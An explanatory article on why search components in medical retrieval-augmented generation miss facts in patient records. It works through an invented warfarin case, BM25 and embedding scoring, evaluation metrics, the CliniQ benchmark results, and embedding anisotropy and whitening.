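# Why retrieval misses patient records and other specialised medical text, and what that means for AI medical answers

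## How retrieval supplies evidence for a medical answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called a retriever picks out passages that seem relevant to a question from a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, write that RAG appeals in medicine because language models on their own produce plausible falsehoods and lack information from after their training. A simpler reason to retrieve patient records is that a model normally has no information about a particular patient.

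Hospitals keep that knowledge in the electronic health record (EHR), a patient's digital file of free-text notes and structured data such as codes, prescriptions and laboratory results. Clinicians at a growing number of hospitals can now ask questions of it in ordinary language. But search models that do well on biomedical literature often miss relevant passages in patient records, and the language model may then write a fluent answer without them.

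### Literature and records

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. For years she took warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. A doctor admitting her to hospital in 2026 sees that she no longer takes it and asks, "Why has she stopped warfarin?"

Clinical systems search two kinds of collection. One is medical literature, where a few relevant lines might read:

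- Journal article: "Among older adults taking warfarin, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole increased the risk of upper gastrointestinal haemorrhage."
- Guideline: "Clinicians should check the INR within one week of starting an interacting antibiotic."
- Case report: "A 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation presented with melena five days after she began an antibiotic for a urinary tract infection."

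The other is her own record:

- Discharge summary, March 2023: "71F AF. Melena x2d, INR 6.1. Coumadin held, not resumed at d/c."
- Progress note, March 2023: "INR rise likely 2/2 Bactrim started 5d PTA for UTI."
- Medication list, 2026: "apixaban 5 mg BID; metoprolol 50 mg daily; pantoprazole 40 mg daily."

Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, and Bactrim is a brand of the antibiotic in the article. Melena is black stool, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The INR measures how slowly blood clots. Doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in patients on warfarin, so 6.1 is dangerously high. "2/2" means "secondary to" and "PTA" means "prior to admission". The record therefore does contain the answer, which is that she bled, her doctors stopped the warfarin, and an antibiotic had probably raised her INR.

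Journal articles use full sentences and standard terms because they are written for strangers, while doctors write notes for colleagues who share their shorthand. Case reports describe single patients, as notes do, but they are written like other journal articles. In *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Mikkelsen (2026) tested search models on dictated clinical notes and published case reports as separate kinds of text. The notes vary in format and narrative structure, while the case reports follow academic conventions.

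Medical literature and patient records also differ in how often they repeat a fact. Many articles report the interaction between warfarin and this antibiotic, so a search that misses one of them loses little. The remark about Bactrim may appear in only one note, and a search that misses that note misses the remark. Other sentences recur for years because staff copy old text into new notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) lists this copying among the things that make records hard to search.

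The doctor's question calls for single-patient retrieval, which searches one patient's notes. Multi-patient retrieval searches many patients' notes, for instance to find everyone who bled on warfarin. The distinction comes from *CliniQ* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a public test of record search built from 1,000 discharge summaries. Its single-patient searches each cover one summary, which averages 16.6 passages, while its multi-patient searches cover all 16,550 passages. A working record is much bigger than one summary. Cahoon and colleagues studied 68 Stanford patients who had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319.

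Some questions about many patients can be answered without searching for passages. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in the UK's National Health Service that turns a question into a database query. It has served 128 staff at 15 practices, which have 148,319 patients in total.

### From notes to ranked passages

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the notes into chunks, which are passages short enough to score one by one. Zhao and colleagues used chunks of 100 words, each sharing ten words with the next, so that a phrase at a boundary may still appear whole in one of them. Cahoon and colleagues used chunks of 4,000 characters with an overlap of 400, and kept the title and date of the source note with every chunk. Mikkelsen compared whole documents, sections, and pieces of 512 and 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and found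 that the choice explained only 0.2% of the variation in results. But those documents had a median length of about 400 tokens, so there was little to split, and the finding may not apply to long charts.

The software next builds an index. For word matching, the index records which words occur in each chunk and how often. For the newer kind of search, it stores a string of numbers for each chunk. When the doctor asks a question, the system converts it to the same form, scores the chunks against it and sorts them. Some systems then use another model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the highest-scoring chunks. The system adds the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, to the language model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

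Cahoon and colleagues set k at 50, which came to roughly 50,000 tokens. The notes of 65 of their 68 patients were longer than that. They also tried skipping search and filling the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) with the most recent notes. This method is easy to build, but a long record can exceed even the largest window, and the model must read all the notes that fit for every question.

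### Scoring by shared words

BM25 is the standard word-matching formula. For a query $q$ and a chunk $d$ it adds up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, $|d|$ is the chunk's length and avgdl is the average chunk length. $N$ is the number of chunks in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, so IDF gives rare words more weight. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating the word can raise the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for length. The Zhao, Mikkelsen and Cahoon papers all used $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$.

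Suppose the patient's record has 200 chunks. Three contain "warfarin" and ten contain "stopped". The software discards "why", "has" and "she" as too common to help. The IDF of "warfarin" is $\ln(197.5/3.5)=4.03$, and that of "stopped" is $\ln(190.5/10.5)=2.90$.

A chunk of average length that contains "warfarin" and "stopped" once each scores $4.03+2.90=6.93$, because the fraction in the formula equals 1 for both words. A chunk of the same length that contains "warfarin" twice but not "stopped" scores $4.03\times 5/3.5=5.76$, so the second occurrence adds less than half as much as the first. If the chunk with both words were twice the average length, its score would fall to 4.78, below that of the other chunk.

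The discharge summary, which contains the phrase "Coumadin held", and the note about Bactrim both score zero. They tie with the 186 other chunks that contain neither query word.

### Scoring by embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a dense retriever ranks chunks by how closely their embeddings match the query's. Developers train such a model on pairs of texts that belong together (contrastive training), which pulls texts of similar meaning towards similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

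$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Texts whose vectors point the same way score 1, and texts whose vectors are at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings are long (the model that Cahoon and colleagues used produces 4,096 numbers per chunk), and the individual numbers have no plain meaning. A simplified embedding might have just three numbers, for how much a text concerns blood thinning, a treatment ending, and infection. The doctor's question becomes (4, 3, 0), and the discharge summary (3, 4, 0). Their dot product is $4\times3+3\times4+0=24$, and each vector has length 5. The similarity is therefore $24/25=0.96$, a close match even though the two texts share no important word.

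The Bactrim note does worse. With the vector (3, 0, 4), since most of it concerns an infection, it scores $12/25=0.48$. Here are six chunks from the invented record, all of average length, under both methods:

| Chunk | Helps to answer? | BM25 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone note: "Stopped warfarin 2d for tooth extraction, now back on." (4, 2, 0) | No | 6.93 | 0.98 |
| Discharge summary: "Coumadin held, not resumed at d/c." (3, 4, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0.96 |
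| Cardiology letter: "GI bleed on warfarin in March. Start apixaban." (4, 1, 0) | Yes | 4.03 | 0.92 |
| Clinic note: "INR 2.4 on warfarin. Continue warfarin." (5, 0, 0) | No | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| Clinic note: "Stopped simvastatin, muscle aches." (0, 5, 0) | No | 2.90 | 0.60 |
| Progress note: "INR rise likely 2/2 Bactrim." (3, 0, 4) | Yes | 0 | 0.48 |

These vectors are made up, and they favour the dense retriever. A real model may or may not place "Coumadin held" near "stopped warfarin", depending on what it learned in training. Even with these favourable vectors, both methods rank a note about a tooth first.

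### What falls outside the top-k

If the system uses the dense ranking with k set to 5, and every other chunk in the record scores below 0.48, the language model receives the first five chunks in the table. Its answer can include that the patient bled in March 2023 with an INR of 6.1 and that her doctors stopped warfarin. It cannot include the antibiotic from the record, because the Bactrim note ranked sixth. Mikkelsen makes the general point that a model cannot recover a document that retrieval failed to find, however well it generates text.

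When retrieval misses a fact, the model may still have learned it in training. This happens fairly often with medical literature, and a capable model can recall that this antibiotic raises the INR. But it cannot recall that this patient took the antibiotic, so training mostly can't make up for a missed patient record. At best, the model can suggest that someone check for an interacting drug.

The other way is to search again. Cahoon and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can call search tools repeatedly. It plans a search, reads the results, updates a draft answer and decides whether to continue. After reading the discharge summary, such a system might search for "INR" and find the Bactrim note, but only if something in the first results prompts that query. The system has little reason to keep searching if its draft already looks complete, as "she bled, so they stopped it" does.

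### Measuring what retrieval found

Researchers score the ranked list and the written answer separately. Three chunks in the example are relevant, and the dense ranking puts them second, third and sixth.

**Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** depends only on the rank of the first relevant result. Here that result is ranked second, so the query scores $1/2=0.5$. MRR is the average of these scores over all queries. If another query had a relevant chunk in first place, the MRR for the two would be $(0.5+1)/2=0.75$.

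**Recall@k** is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k results. Recall@5 here is $2/3=0.67$.

**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG)** also gives more weight to relevant results that appear early. Each relevant result at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to a total, which is divided by the total for a perfect ranking. The total for the five results is $0.63+0.50=1.13$. With all three relevant chunks at the top, it would be $1+0.63+0.50=2.13$, so nDCG@5 is $1.13/2.13=0.53$.

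**Fact recall** is the share of facts in a verified reference answer that the system's answer also contains. Suppose the reference answer contains four facts: the patient stopped warfarin in March 2023, she had bled, her INR was 6.1, and an antibiotic had probably raised it. An answer with only the first three scores $3/4=0.75$.

The missing quarter is an omission, meaning a clinically relevant fact that is in the record but not in the answer. It could matter a good deal, because a bleed triggered by an antibiotic is weaker evidence against warfarin than a bleed without such a trigger. Cahoon and colleagues' fact recall weights every fact equally, so leaving out the exact INR would have lowered the score by the same amount. They also use a language model to judge whether each fact is present. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.51 and 0.60 against two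 human annotators, who scored 0.61 against each other.

MRR ignores every relevant result after the first, which matters for records. In this example, it stays at 0.5 whether the Bactrim note comes sixth or two-hundredth. Recall depends heavily on k. In the multi-patient half of CliniQ, a disease query has 98 relevant chunks on average, so even a perfect top five would have a recall of about 0.05. Zhao and colleagues report recall@100, MRR and nDCG@10 for that half. For single-patient searches, they score the ranking of the whole summary with no cutoff.

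### Systems already in hospitals

Duke University's health system opened a record-search assistant called Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts on July 9, 2026. Scout runs inside Epic, the health system's electronic health record software. It searches notes, laboratory results and medications in several steps, and links its claims to their sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks, each about one patient, by 2,635 users over the 11 months to early August, including a trial and a limited launch. Summaries made up 40% of tasks and plain look-ups 16%.

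Stanford's Shah Lab reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions for its assistant, ChatEHR, as of July 2026. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant run by a Brussels hospital that draws on both patient records and literature.

Commercial products are also combining the two collections. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that ChatGPT for Healthcare can read Epic records through a new link and has direct access to PubMed, the main index of medical articles, and eight other public sources. The announcement does not explain how the software chooses passages from a long record. Epic says the link uses freely available interfaces, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query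 Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026), so other developers could presumably build the same thing. The publisher Elsevier has 56 clinicians at four sites testing ClinicalKey AI with patient charts. Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026) notes that the early evaluations measured perceived usefulness and that patient outcomes have not yet been reported.

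Running costs also affect what these systems can find. Scout's users could at first search a patient's entire history, at a median cost of $1.51 a task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Yeh and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the all-time option and replaced it with a two-year window. If two years is now the longest option, the search excludes records of a bleed in March 2023 before any ranking begins.

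## Why retrievers trained on medical literature do less well on patient notes

Whether a dense retriever places "Coumadin held" near "stopped warfarin" depends on its training. Either the training texts or the training task can be poorly suited to patient notes. Most biomedical retrievers were trained on journal articles. Some well-known biomedical models were never trained for retrieval but are still used in search systems.

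### Learning from pairs

Contrastive training starts with a language model that already turns text into vectors, and with a large stock of pairs. Each pair consists of a query and a passage that answers it. One round goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch of pairs, often hundreds or thousands at a time.
2. The model computes an embedding for every query and every passage in the batch.
3. The software scores each query against every passage. The query's own passage counts as right, and all the others count as wrong.
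4. A loss function turns the scores into one number, which is high when wrong passages score close to the right one.
5. The software adjusts the model slightly to lower that number, then draws the next batch.

The usual loss function is called InfoNCE. For a query $q_i$ whose own passage is $p_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,\text{sim}(q_i,p_j)/\tau}}$$

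The sum runs over every passage in the batch, and sim is the cosine similarity or the dot product. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant. The smaller it is, the more the non-matching passages most similar to the query dominate the sum.

Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and one query has a similarity of 0.8 with its own passage and of 0.6 and 0.5 with the other two. With $\tau=0.1$ the exponentials are $e^8=2981$, $e^6=403$ and $e^5=148$. The right passage's share of their sum is $2981/3532=0.84$, so the loss is $-\log 0.84=0.17$. If training raises that passage's similarity to 0.9, its share rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. Training also pushes the wrong passages away in proportion to their shares. The passage at 0.6 has a share of 0.11 and the one at 0.5 has 0.04, so the closer one is pushed nearly three times as hard.

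If a training batch contains a question about warfarin, most of its randomly chosen passages will be about something else. These are easy to rule out, so the model soon has nothing left to learn from them. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but aren't. For the question "Why has she stopped warfarin?", the phone note about a tooth extraction would be a good hard negative.

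The formula contains only the pairs in the batch. If no batch pairs a question about stopping warfarin with a line like "Coumadin held, not resumed at d/c", the training never rewards the model for matching them. The model may still match them, because it learned earlier that the two drug names occur in similar sentences, or because some other training pair was similar enough. But nobody can tell how well it does this without testing it.

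### MedCPT and BMRetriever

Two families of biomedical retriever, MedCPT from 2023 and BMRetriever from 2024, show what such models have usually been trained on. Both are old by now, but they still matter because the main tests of record search include them, and because He and colleagues list MedCPT as a component of several biomedical RAG systems.

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, built training pairs from PubMed search logs by matching each query with the articles users clicked on. Three years of logs yielded 87 million queries and 255 million pairs. The loss trains the model to pick the article for a query and the query for an article, giving more weight to pairs with more clicks. The model uses only each article's title and abstract.

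About 79 million of the 87 million queries were either single words or phrases that appeared verbatim in every clicked article. Jin and colleagues call these relatively simple to match and left them out when training MedCPT's re-ranker, but they used all of them to train the retriever. Roughly nine in ten of the retriever's training queries were therefore of little use for learning synonyms, let alone hospital shorthand.

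On the five biomedical tasks in BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests, MedCPT with its re-ranker had an average nDCG@10 of 0.510, compared with 0.454 for BM25. A Google model averaged 0.398, despite having 4.8 billion parameters to MedCPT's 330 million. MedCPT's results were impressive in 2023, but they depend on the re-ranker, since the retriever alone averaged 0.443, slightly below BM25.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BMRetriever*, used a broader mix of training data for their four models, which range from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The first stage used about ten million unlabelled pairs, most of them from PubMed. An article's title served as the query and its abstract as the passage. If a document had no title, they paired two separate passages from it.

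The second stage used 1.4 million pairs. Some came from public sets of medical questions, dialogues between patients and doctors, general web questions, and a collection of clinical sentence pairs called MedNLI. Others were synthetic. GPT-3.5 wrote queries to go with articles, and about 420,000 of those queries passed a quality filter. GPT-4 wrote both the queries and the passages for another 20,000 examples. One published example answers the query "Potential health hazards related to obesity" with a paragraph of textbook prose that looks nothing like a discharge summary.

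On four literature tasks, BMRetriever's average score ranged from 0.508 for the smallest model to 0.551 for the largest, while BM25 averaged 0.451. E5-Mistral, a general-domain retriever with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.546. Even on medical literature, specialised training gave the largest BMRetriever model an advantage of only 0.005 over E5-Mistral.

Another test in the BMRetriever paper shows how narrow the effect of training can be. It uses iCliniq, a dataset of questions that patients posted online and doctors' replies. MedCPT's recall@5 was 27%, while E5-Large-v2, a general-domain retriever of roughly similar size, reached 58%. The gap was much smaller on a test of finding articles, where MedCPT scored 66% and E5-Large-v2 scored 72%. The iCliniq text is all medical, but it does not look like PubMed queries and abstracts. The smallest BMRetriever, whose training included medical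 dialogues, reached 61% on iCliniq.

### CliniQ

Zhao and colleagues built CliniQ to test retrievers directly on patient records. It uses 1,000 discharge summaries sampled at random from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified critical-care records. The queries came from the codes and prescriptions attached to each hospital stay. The researchers merged very specific diagnosis codes into broader ones, so that a long entry about an unconfirmed form of tuberculosis became "Pulmonary tuberculosis", and removed doses from drug names. This left 1,246 queries: 329 diseases, 365 procedures and 552 drugs. The queries average about three words, and 43% are a single word. CliniQ therefore tests whether a system can look up a term, which is simpler than answering a question such as "Why has she stopped warfarin?"

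The dataset has 77,206 relevance judgments, each of which marks a chunk as relevant to a query. Software first marked every chunk that contained the query word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each patient's remaining chunks and judged whether they were relevant to that patient's codes. Two senior medical students checked 5,221 of the automatic labels, which covered 141 chunks from ten patients, and settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement with the settled labels, corrected for chance, was 0.985 for GPT-4o and 0.989 and 0.992 for the students' original labels. Most of the errors, both GPT-4o's and the students', came from marking a chunk as implying a condition when the link was weak.

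These labels are good, but they count exact matches for all 1,000 patients and count synonyms and implied findings only for patients whose hospital codes include the query. Those codes are far from complete. If a retriever finds "HTN" in the notes of a patient with no hypertension code, CliniQ scores that as a mistake. This probably favours word matching in multi-patient search. Single-patient search avoids the problem because every query comes from the patient's own codes.

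The table below gives the main results as percentages. For each relevant chunk, mean average precision (MAP) takes the share of results down to that chunk that are relevant, then averages those shares. Unlike MRR, it is higher when all the relevant chunks appear early, not just the first. "BM25 + synonyms" adds equivalent and narrower terms from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, to each query.

| Model | Training | Parameters | One patient: MRR | One patient: MAP | All patients: MRR | All patients: nDCG@10 | All patients: recall@100 |
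|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | – | 71.7 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 39.0 |
| BM25 + synonyms | none | – | 74.1 | 64.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
| bge-base | general | 110M | 82.5 | 74.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 39.5 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | general | 1.5B | 81.9 | 74.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 38.0 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | general | 7B | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 48.0 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | general | 7B | 86.6 | 80.2 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 51.5 |
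| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | general | undisclosed | 85.2 | 78.4 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 48.8 |
| MedCPT (retriever only) | biomedical | 220M | 84.2 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 50.1 | 42.0 |
| BMRetriever-410M | biomedical | 410M | 76.1 | 67.6 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 31.7 |
| BMRetriever-2B | biomedical | 2B | 80.3 | 72.2 | 46.7 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| BMRetriever-7B | biomedical | 7B | 83.7 | 75.9 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 45.1 |

The single-patient scores look high partly because each query searches few chunks. A summary has about 17, of which about three are relevant to a typical query. Ranking them at random would give an average MRR of about 39%. BM25 scores well above that but still comes last, because a patient's notes often express the query in other words.

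Across all patients, however, MedCPT's MRR is 47.2, well below the 59.2 that BM25 achieves with no training. NV-Embed-v2, the best general-domain model overall, reaches 59.5, about the same as BM25 at the top of the ranking, but it finds more of the relevant chunks within the first hundred results.

Those recall figures understate how well every model performs, because common diseases presumably have far more than 100 relevant chunks each. If a disease has 400, even a perfect system would have a recall@100 of only 25%. This limit is the same for all the models, so it affects their scores more than their ranking.

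### How far the training text explains the results

Zhao and colleagues conclude that general-domain retrievers beat biomedical ones. They suggest this is likely because patient records fall outside the text the biomedical models were trained on. Comparing bge-base with MedCPT seems to support them at first. The two models are similar in size, since MedCPT splits its 220 million parameters between a query encoder and a document encoder. In multi-patient search, bge-base scores almost 8 MRR points higher than MedCPT.

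Within one patient's notes, however, MedCPT leads by 84.2 to 82.5, and its advantage in MAP is larger. It also has the better recall@100 across all patients. Its weakness is in placing a relevant chunk at the very top when there are thousands of others to rank. Unfamiliarity with clinical notes alone doesn't explain this, because the chunks are the same in both settings and MedCPT should then lose on all of these measures.

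One possible reason is that MedCPT confuses similar names. Jin and colleagues point out that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. A collection of 16,550 chunks will contain many such close matches that could outrank the right answer, while a summary of 17 chunks may contain none. This would hurt any model that represents a name by its rough meaning, whatever text it was trained on.

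A model's size also seems to matter more than the subject it was trained on. Among models with 7 billion parameters, BMRetriever's multi-patient MRR is 59.0, compared with 59.5 and 60.4 for the two general-domain models. The half-point gap between BMRetriever and the closer of the two is too small, over 1,246 queries, to show that either is better. Within the BMRetriever family, the 7B model beats the 2B model by 12 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two started from different language models and the 7B model used only a million passages in its first stage of training, a tenth of what the smaller ones used.

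A model's scores on literature and on patient records can't be compared directly, because CliniQ, the records benchmark, has different queries, a different number of relevant passages for each, and many one-word drug names that suit word matching. MedCPT's nDCG@10 averages 47 on the four literature tasks in the BMRetriever paper and 50 on CliniQ, but this doesn't mean that it does slightly better on records. The score for BM25, which matches words, also rises, from 45 to 60.

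It is safer to compare each model with BM25 on the same test. MedCPT goes from 2 points ahead of BM25 on literature to 10 behind on patient records, BMRetriever-2B from 9 ahead to 11 behind, and BMRetriever-7B from 10 ahead to roughly level. These large drops fit the idea that skill on literature does not carry over to records. But blaming biomedical training in particular would require evidence that general-domain retrievers lose less, and the two papers have no general-domain retriever in common.

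Better evidence comes from keeping the same model and changing its training pairs. In *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025), Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues further trained GTE-base, a general-domain retriever, on two million medical pairs. About 311,000 of these came from hospital notes in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and matched the history of a patient's illness with the complaint that brought them in. The model's average score on tasks built from those notes rose from 0.53 to 0.61. On PubMed tasks it fell from 0.90 to 0.87, even though 572,000 of the new pairs came from PubMed.

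So the pairs do matter, and improving results on one kind of text can make them slightly worse on another. The averages combine retrieval with other tasks, such as sorting notes into categories. The training and test notes also came from the same database, so the gain might well be smaller at a different hospital. A benchmark by Mikkelsen also found that results depended on the kind of text. With keyword queries on published case reports, MedCPT beat the general-domain models (an MRR of 0.57, against 0.46 for the best of them), but it trailed on dictated notes (0.62 against 0.77).

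The training text is therefore probably part of the explanation for MedCPT and the smaller BMRetrievers, though CliniQ alone is weak evidence for it.

### Models that learned to fill in missing words

All of the dense models in CliniQ went through contrastive training. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT did not, and they fail on a much larger scale.

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT both descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is trained by hiding some of the words in a text and having the model predict them from the rest. Given "Coumadin ___, not resumed at d/c", it should learn to predict "held" or "stopped". BioBERT continued this training on PubMed abstracts and full articles. Several models share the name ClinicalBERT, and they continued the training on hospital notes.

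Gap-filling teaches a model much about medical language. But the training loss only compares a predicted word with the hidden word, never one passage with another. To use such a model for search, developers usually average the vectors of all the words in a passage and treat the result as an embedding. The training gives no reason to expect passages with similar meanings to have similar averages, or passages with different meanings to have different ones.

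Models trained on hospital notes can still do worse at retrieval than ordinary BERT, so unfamiliar text is not the whole problem. Khodadad and colleagues tested two versions of ClinicalBERT, and also BlueBERT, which was trained on both PubMed and MIMIC notes. Across twelve medical retrieval tasks, the three averaged 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.08 for ordinary BERT and 0.41 for GTE-base in its original general-domain form.

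The same thing happens on medical literature. Jin and colleagues built the retriever MedCPT from PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model trained to predict missing words. On four of the literature tasks, PubMedBERT scored between 0.004 and 0.059, while MedCPT scored between 0.123 and 0.724 after contrastive training. Xu and colleagues found that the language models used to build BMRetriever scored below 0.03 on every dataset before contrastive training. Those models had been trained to predict the next word, so the weakness is not limited to BERT.

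Even so, He and colleagues list biomedical RAG systems that use BioBERT or PubMedBERT as the retriever, including one from 2025 that extracts information from clinical text. Some of their developers may have trained the models further, but any who did not were probably using a retriever far worse than BM25.

### Embeddings in a narrow cone

When researchers look at the embeddings from a gap-filling model, they find that nearly all of them point the same way. This is called anisotropy. The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between documents picked at random:

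$$A=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

Here $P$ is a sample of document pairs. Two random documents usually have little to do with each other, so a model that separates meanings well should give a fairly low $A$.

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, measured $A$ on dictated notes, published case reports and synthetic notes, using 10,000 random pairs for each measurement. BioBERT's average was 0.958, ClinicalBERT's was 0.930 and ordinary BERT's was 0.926. A cosine of 0.958 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. BioLORD-2023, a biomedical model whose training explicitly rewards spreading the embeddings out, had the lowest average, 0.300, or about 73 degrees.

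A retriever can still rank passages correctly when their embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If every embedding contained exactly the same large shared part, all the scores would rise together and the order would stay the same. The ranking can go wrong when the shared part varies slightly from passage to passage, because that variation can affect the scores more than large differences in the much smaller part specific to each passage.

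The invented vectors for the patient on warfarin show how. The doctor's question was (4, 3, 0), the discharge summary that helps to answer it was (3, 4, 0), and a useless note about stopping simvastatin was (0, 5, 0). Their similarities to the question were 0.96 and 0.60, so the right one was far ahead. Now give each vector a fourth number that has nothing to do with the question, such as how much its wording resembles ordinary prose. Let it be 20 for the question, 20 for the simvastatin note, and 10 for the terse discharge summary:

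$$\cos(\text{question},\text{summary})=\frac{12+12+0+200}{\sqrt{425}\,\sqrt{125}}=0.972$$

$$\cos(\text{question},\text{simvastatin})=\frac{0+15+0+400}{\sqrt{425}\,\sqrt{425}}=0.976$$

Both scores are now close to 1, and the wrong note ranks higher. The first three numbers are still enough to rank the notes correctly, but the fourth outweighs them.

The average cosine is a rough guide all the same. BioLORD has the most spread-out embeddings in the study, yet bge-base, whose embeddings are considerably more crowded, retrieves better. A second measure, the participation ratio, follows retrieval more closely. It estimates how many independent directions the embeddings really use:

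$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

Each $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction and 100 if it is spread equally over 100 directions. Across the study's 13 model set-ups, the rank correlation between this ratio and MRR was 0.74.

### Where in the model the damage happens

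A model of this kind processes text in layers, typically twelve, and each layer revises the vectors from the one before. Mikkelsen tested retrieval with the embeddings from each layer separately, using the three collections of 100 documents each. GPT-4o wrote the queries from descriptive data about each document, and every query had one correct answer.

In bge-base, MRR fell from 0.400 in the first layer to 0.106 in the fourth, then rose to 0.872 in the last. Nearly all of the recovery came in the last layer or two, where the embeddings suddenly spread out. In BioBERT, MRR fell from 0.350 to 0.170 and recovered only to 0.398. This fits how the two models were trained. Contrastive training, which BioBERT did not have, scores the output of the final layer, so that is where a model learns to separate passages.

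Four of the models share BERT's basic design, which makes it possible to compare the effects of subject and task. These are their MRRs at the final layer:

| | Gap-filling only | With retrieval training |
|---|---|---|
| General text | BERT: 0.250 | bge-base: 0.872 |
| Biomedical text | BioBERT: 0.398 | MedCPT: 0.816 |

Biomedical text adds 0.15 for a model that has learned only to fill gaps (left-hand column), while retrieval training adds 0.62 (top row). After retrieval training, the subject of a model's text makes only a small difference, and here the general-domain model does better. The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For instance, MedCPT was built from PubMedBERT rather than BioBERT, and the models learned from different amounts of data. But a gap of 0.62 is large enough that these differences probably don't change the conclusion.

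The test was easy. BM25 scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections, about as well as the best embedding models or better. Real records are larger and more repetitive than these collections, and several notes may be relevant to the same query. When Mikkelsen repeated the test on 400 and 500 documents, the ranking of the BERT-sized models hardly changed.

### Correcting the embeddings afterwards

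Since the useful information may still be there underneath the shared part, it is tempting to remove the shared part and keep the model. Mikkelsen tried this with a method called ZCA whitening, which needs no retraining:

$$x'=\frac{W(x-\mu)}{\lVert W(x-\mu)\rVert},\qquad W=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

The first step subtracts $\mu$, the average of all the document embeddings, which removes what they have in common. The matrix $U$ holds the directions in which the embeddings vary, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. Multiplying by $W$ shrinks the directions with a lot of variance and stretches those with little, so that all count about equally. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. Queries go through the same transformation. In the warfarin example, whitening would shrink the fourth number, because it varies the most.

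Mikkelsen fitted the whitening transformation on 80 documents at a time and tested it on the other 20. The gap-filling models improved greatly. BioBERT rose from 0.396 to 0.592, ClinicalBERT from 0.229 to 0.436 and ordinary BERT from 0.250 to 0.449. Models whose final layers already spread the embeddings out got slightly worse. MedCPT fell from 0.816 to 0.770 and bge-base from 0.872 to 0.826, presumably because whitening also stretches directions that contain mostly noise.

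E5-Mistral gained the most from whitening, although it had already been trained for retrieval and scores near the top on medical literature. With its recommended settings it scored only 0.318 here, and whitening raised that to 0.622. Averaging its word vectors and dropping its usual instruction text raised the score to 0.663 without any whitening. Mikkelsen attributes the low score to the geometry of the embeddings, but a result this far out of line with the model's record elsewhere could also come from a problem in the set-up.

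The results of whitening also depend heavily on the choice of $\varepsilon$. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and 80 documents can show the variance in at most 79 of them, so $\varepsilon$ determines how the rest are scaled. Changing it moved one model's MRR by as much as 0.75, and for several models it turned a gain into a loss. A hospital with a million notes could estimate the variance properly, but nobody has yet published a test of whitening on that scale. There may be little reason to run one for BioBERT, which even after whitening scored 0.28 lower than bge-base without it.

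## Abbreviations, drug names and implied findings that retrievers miss

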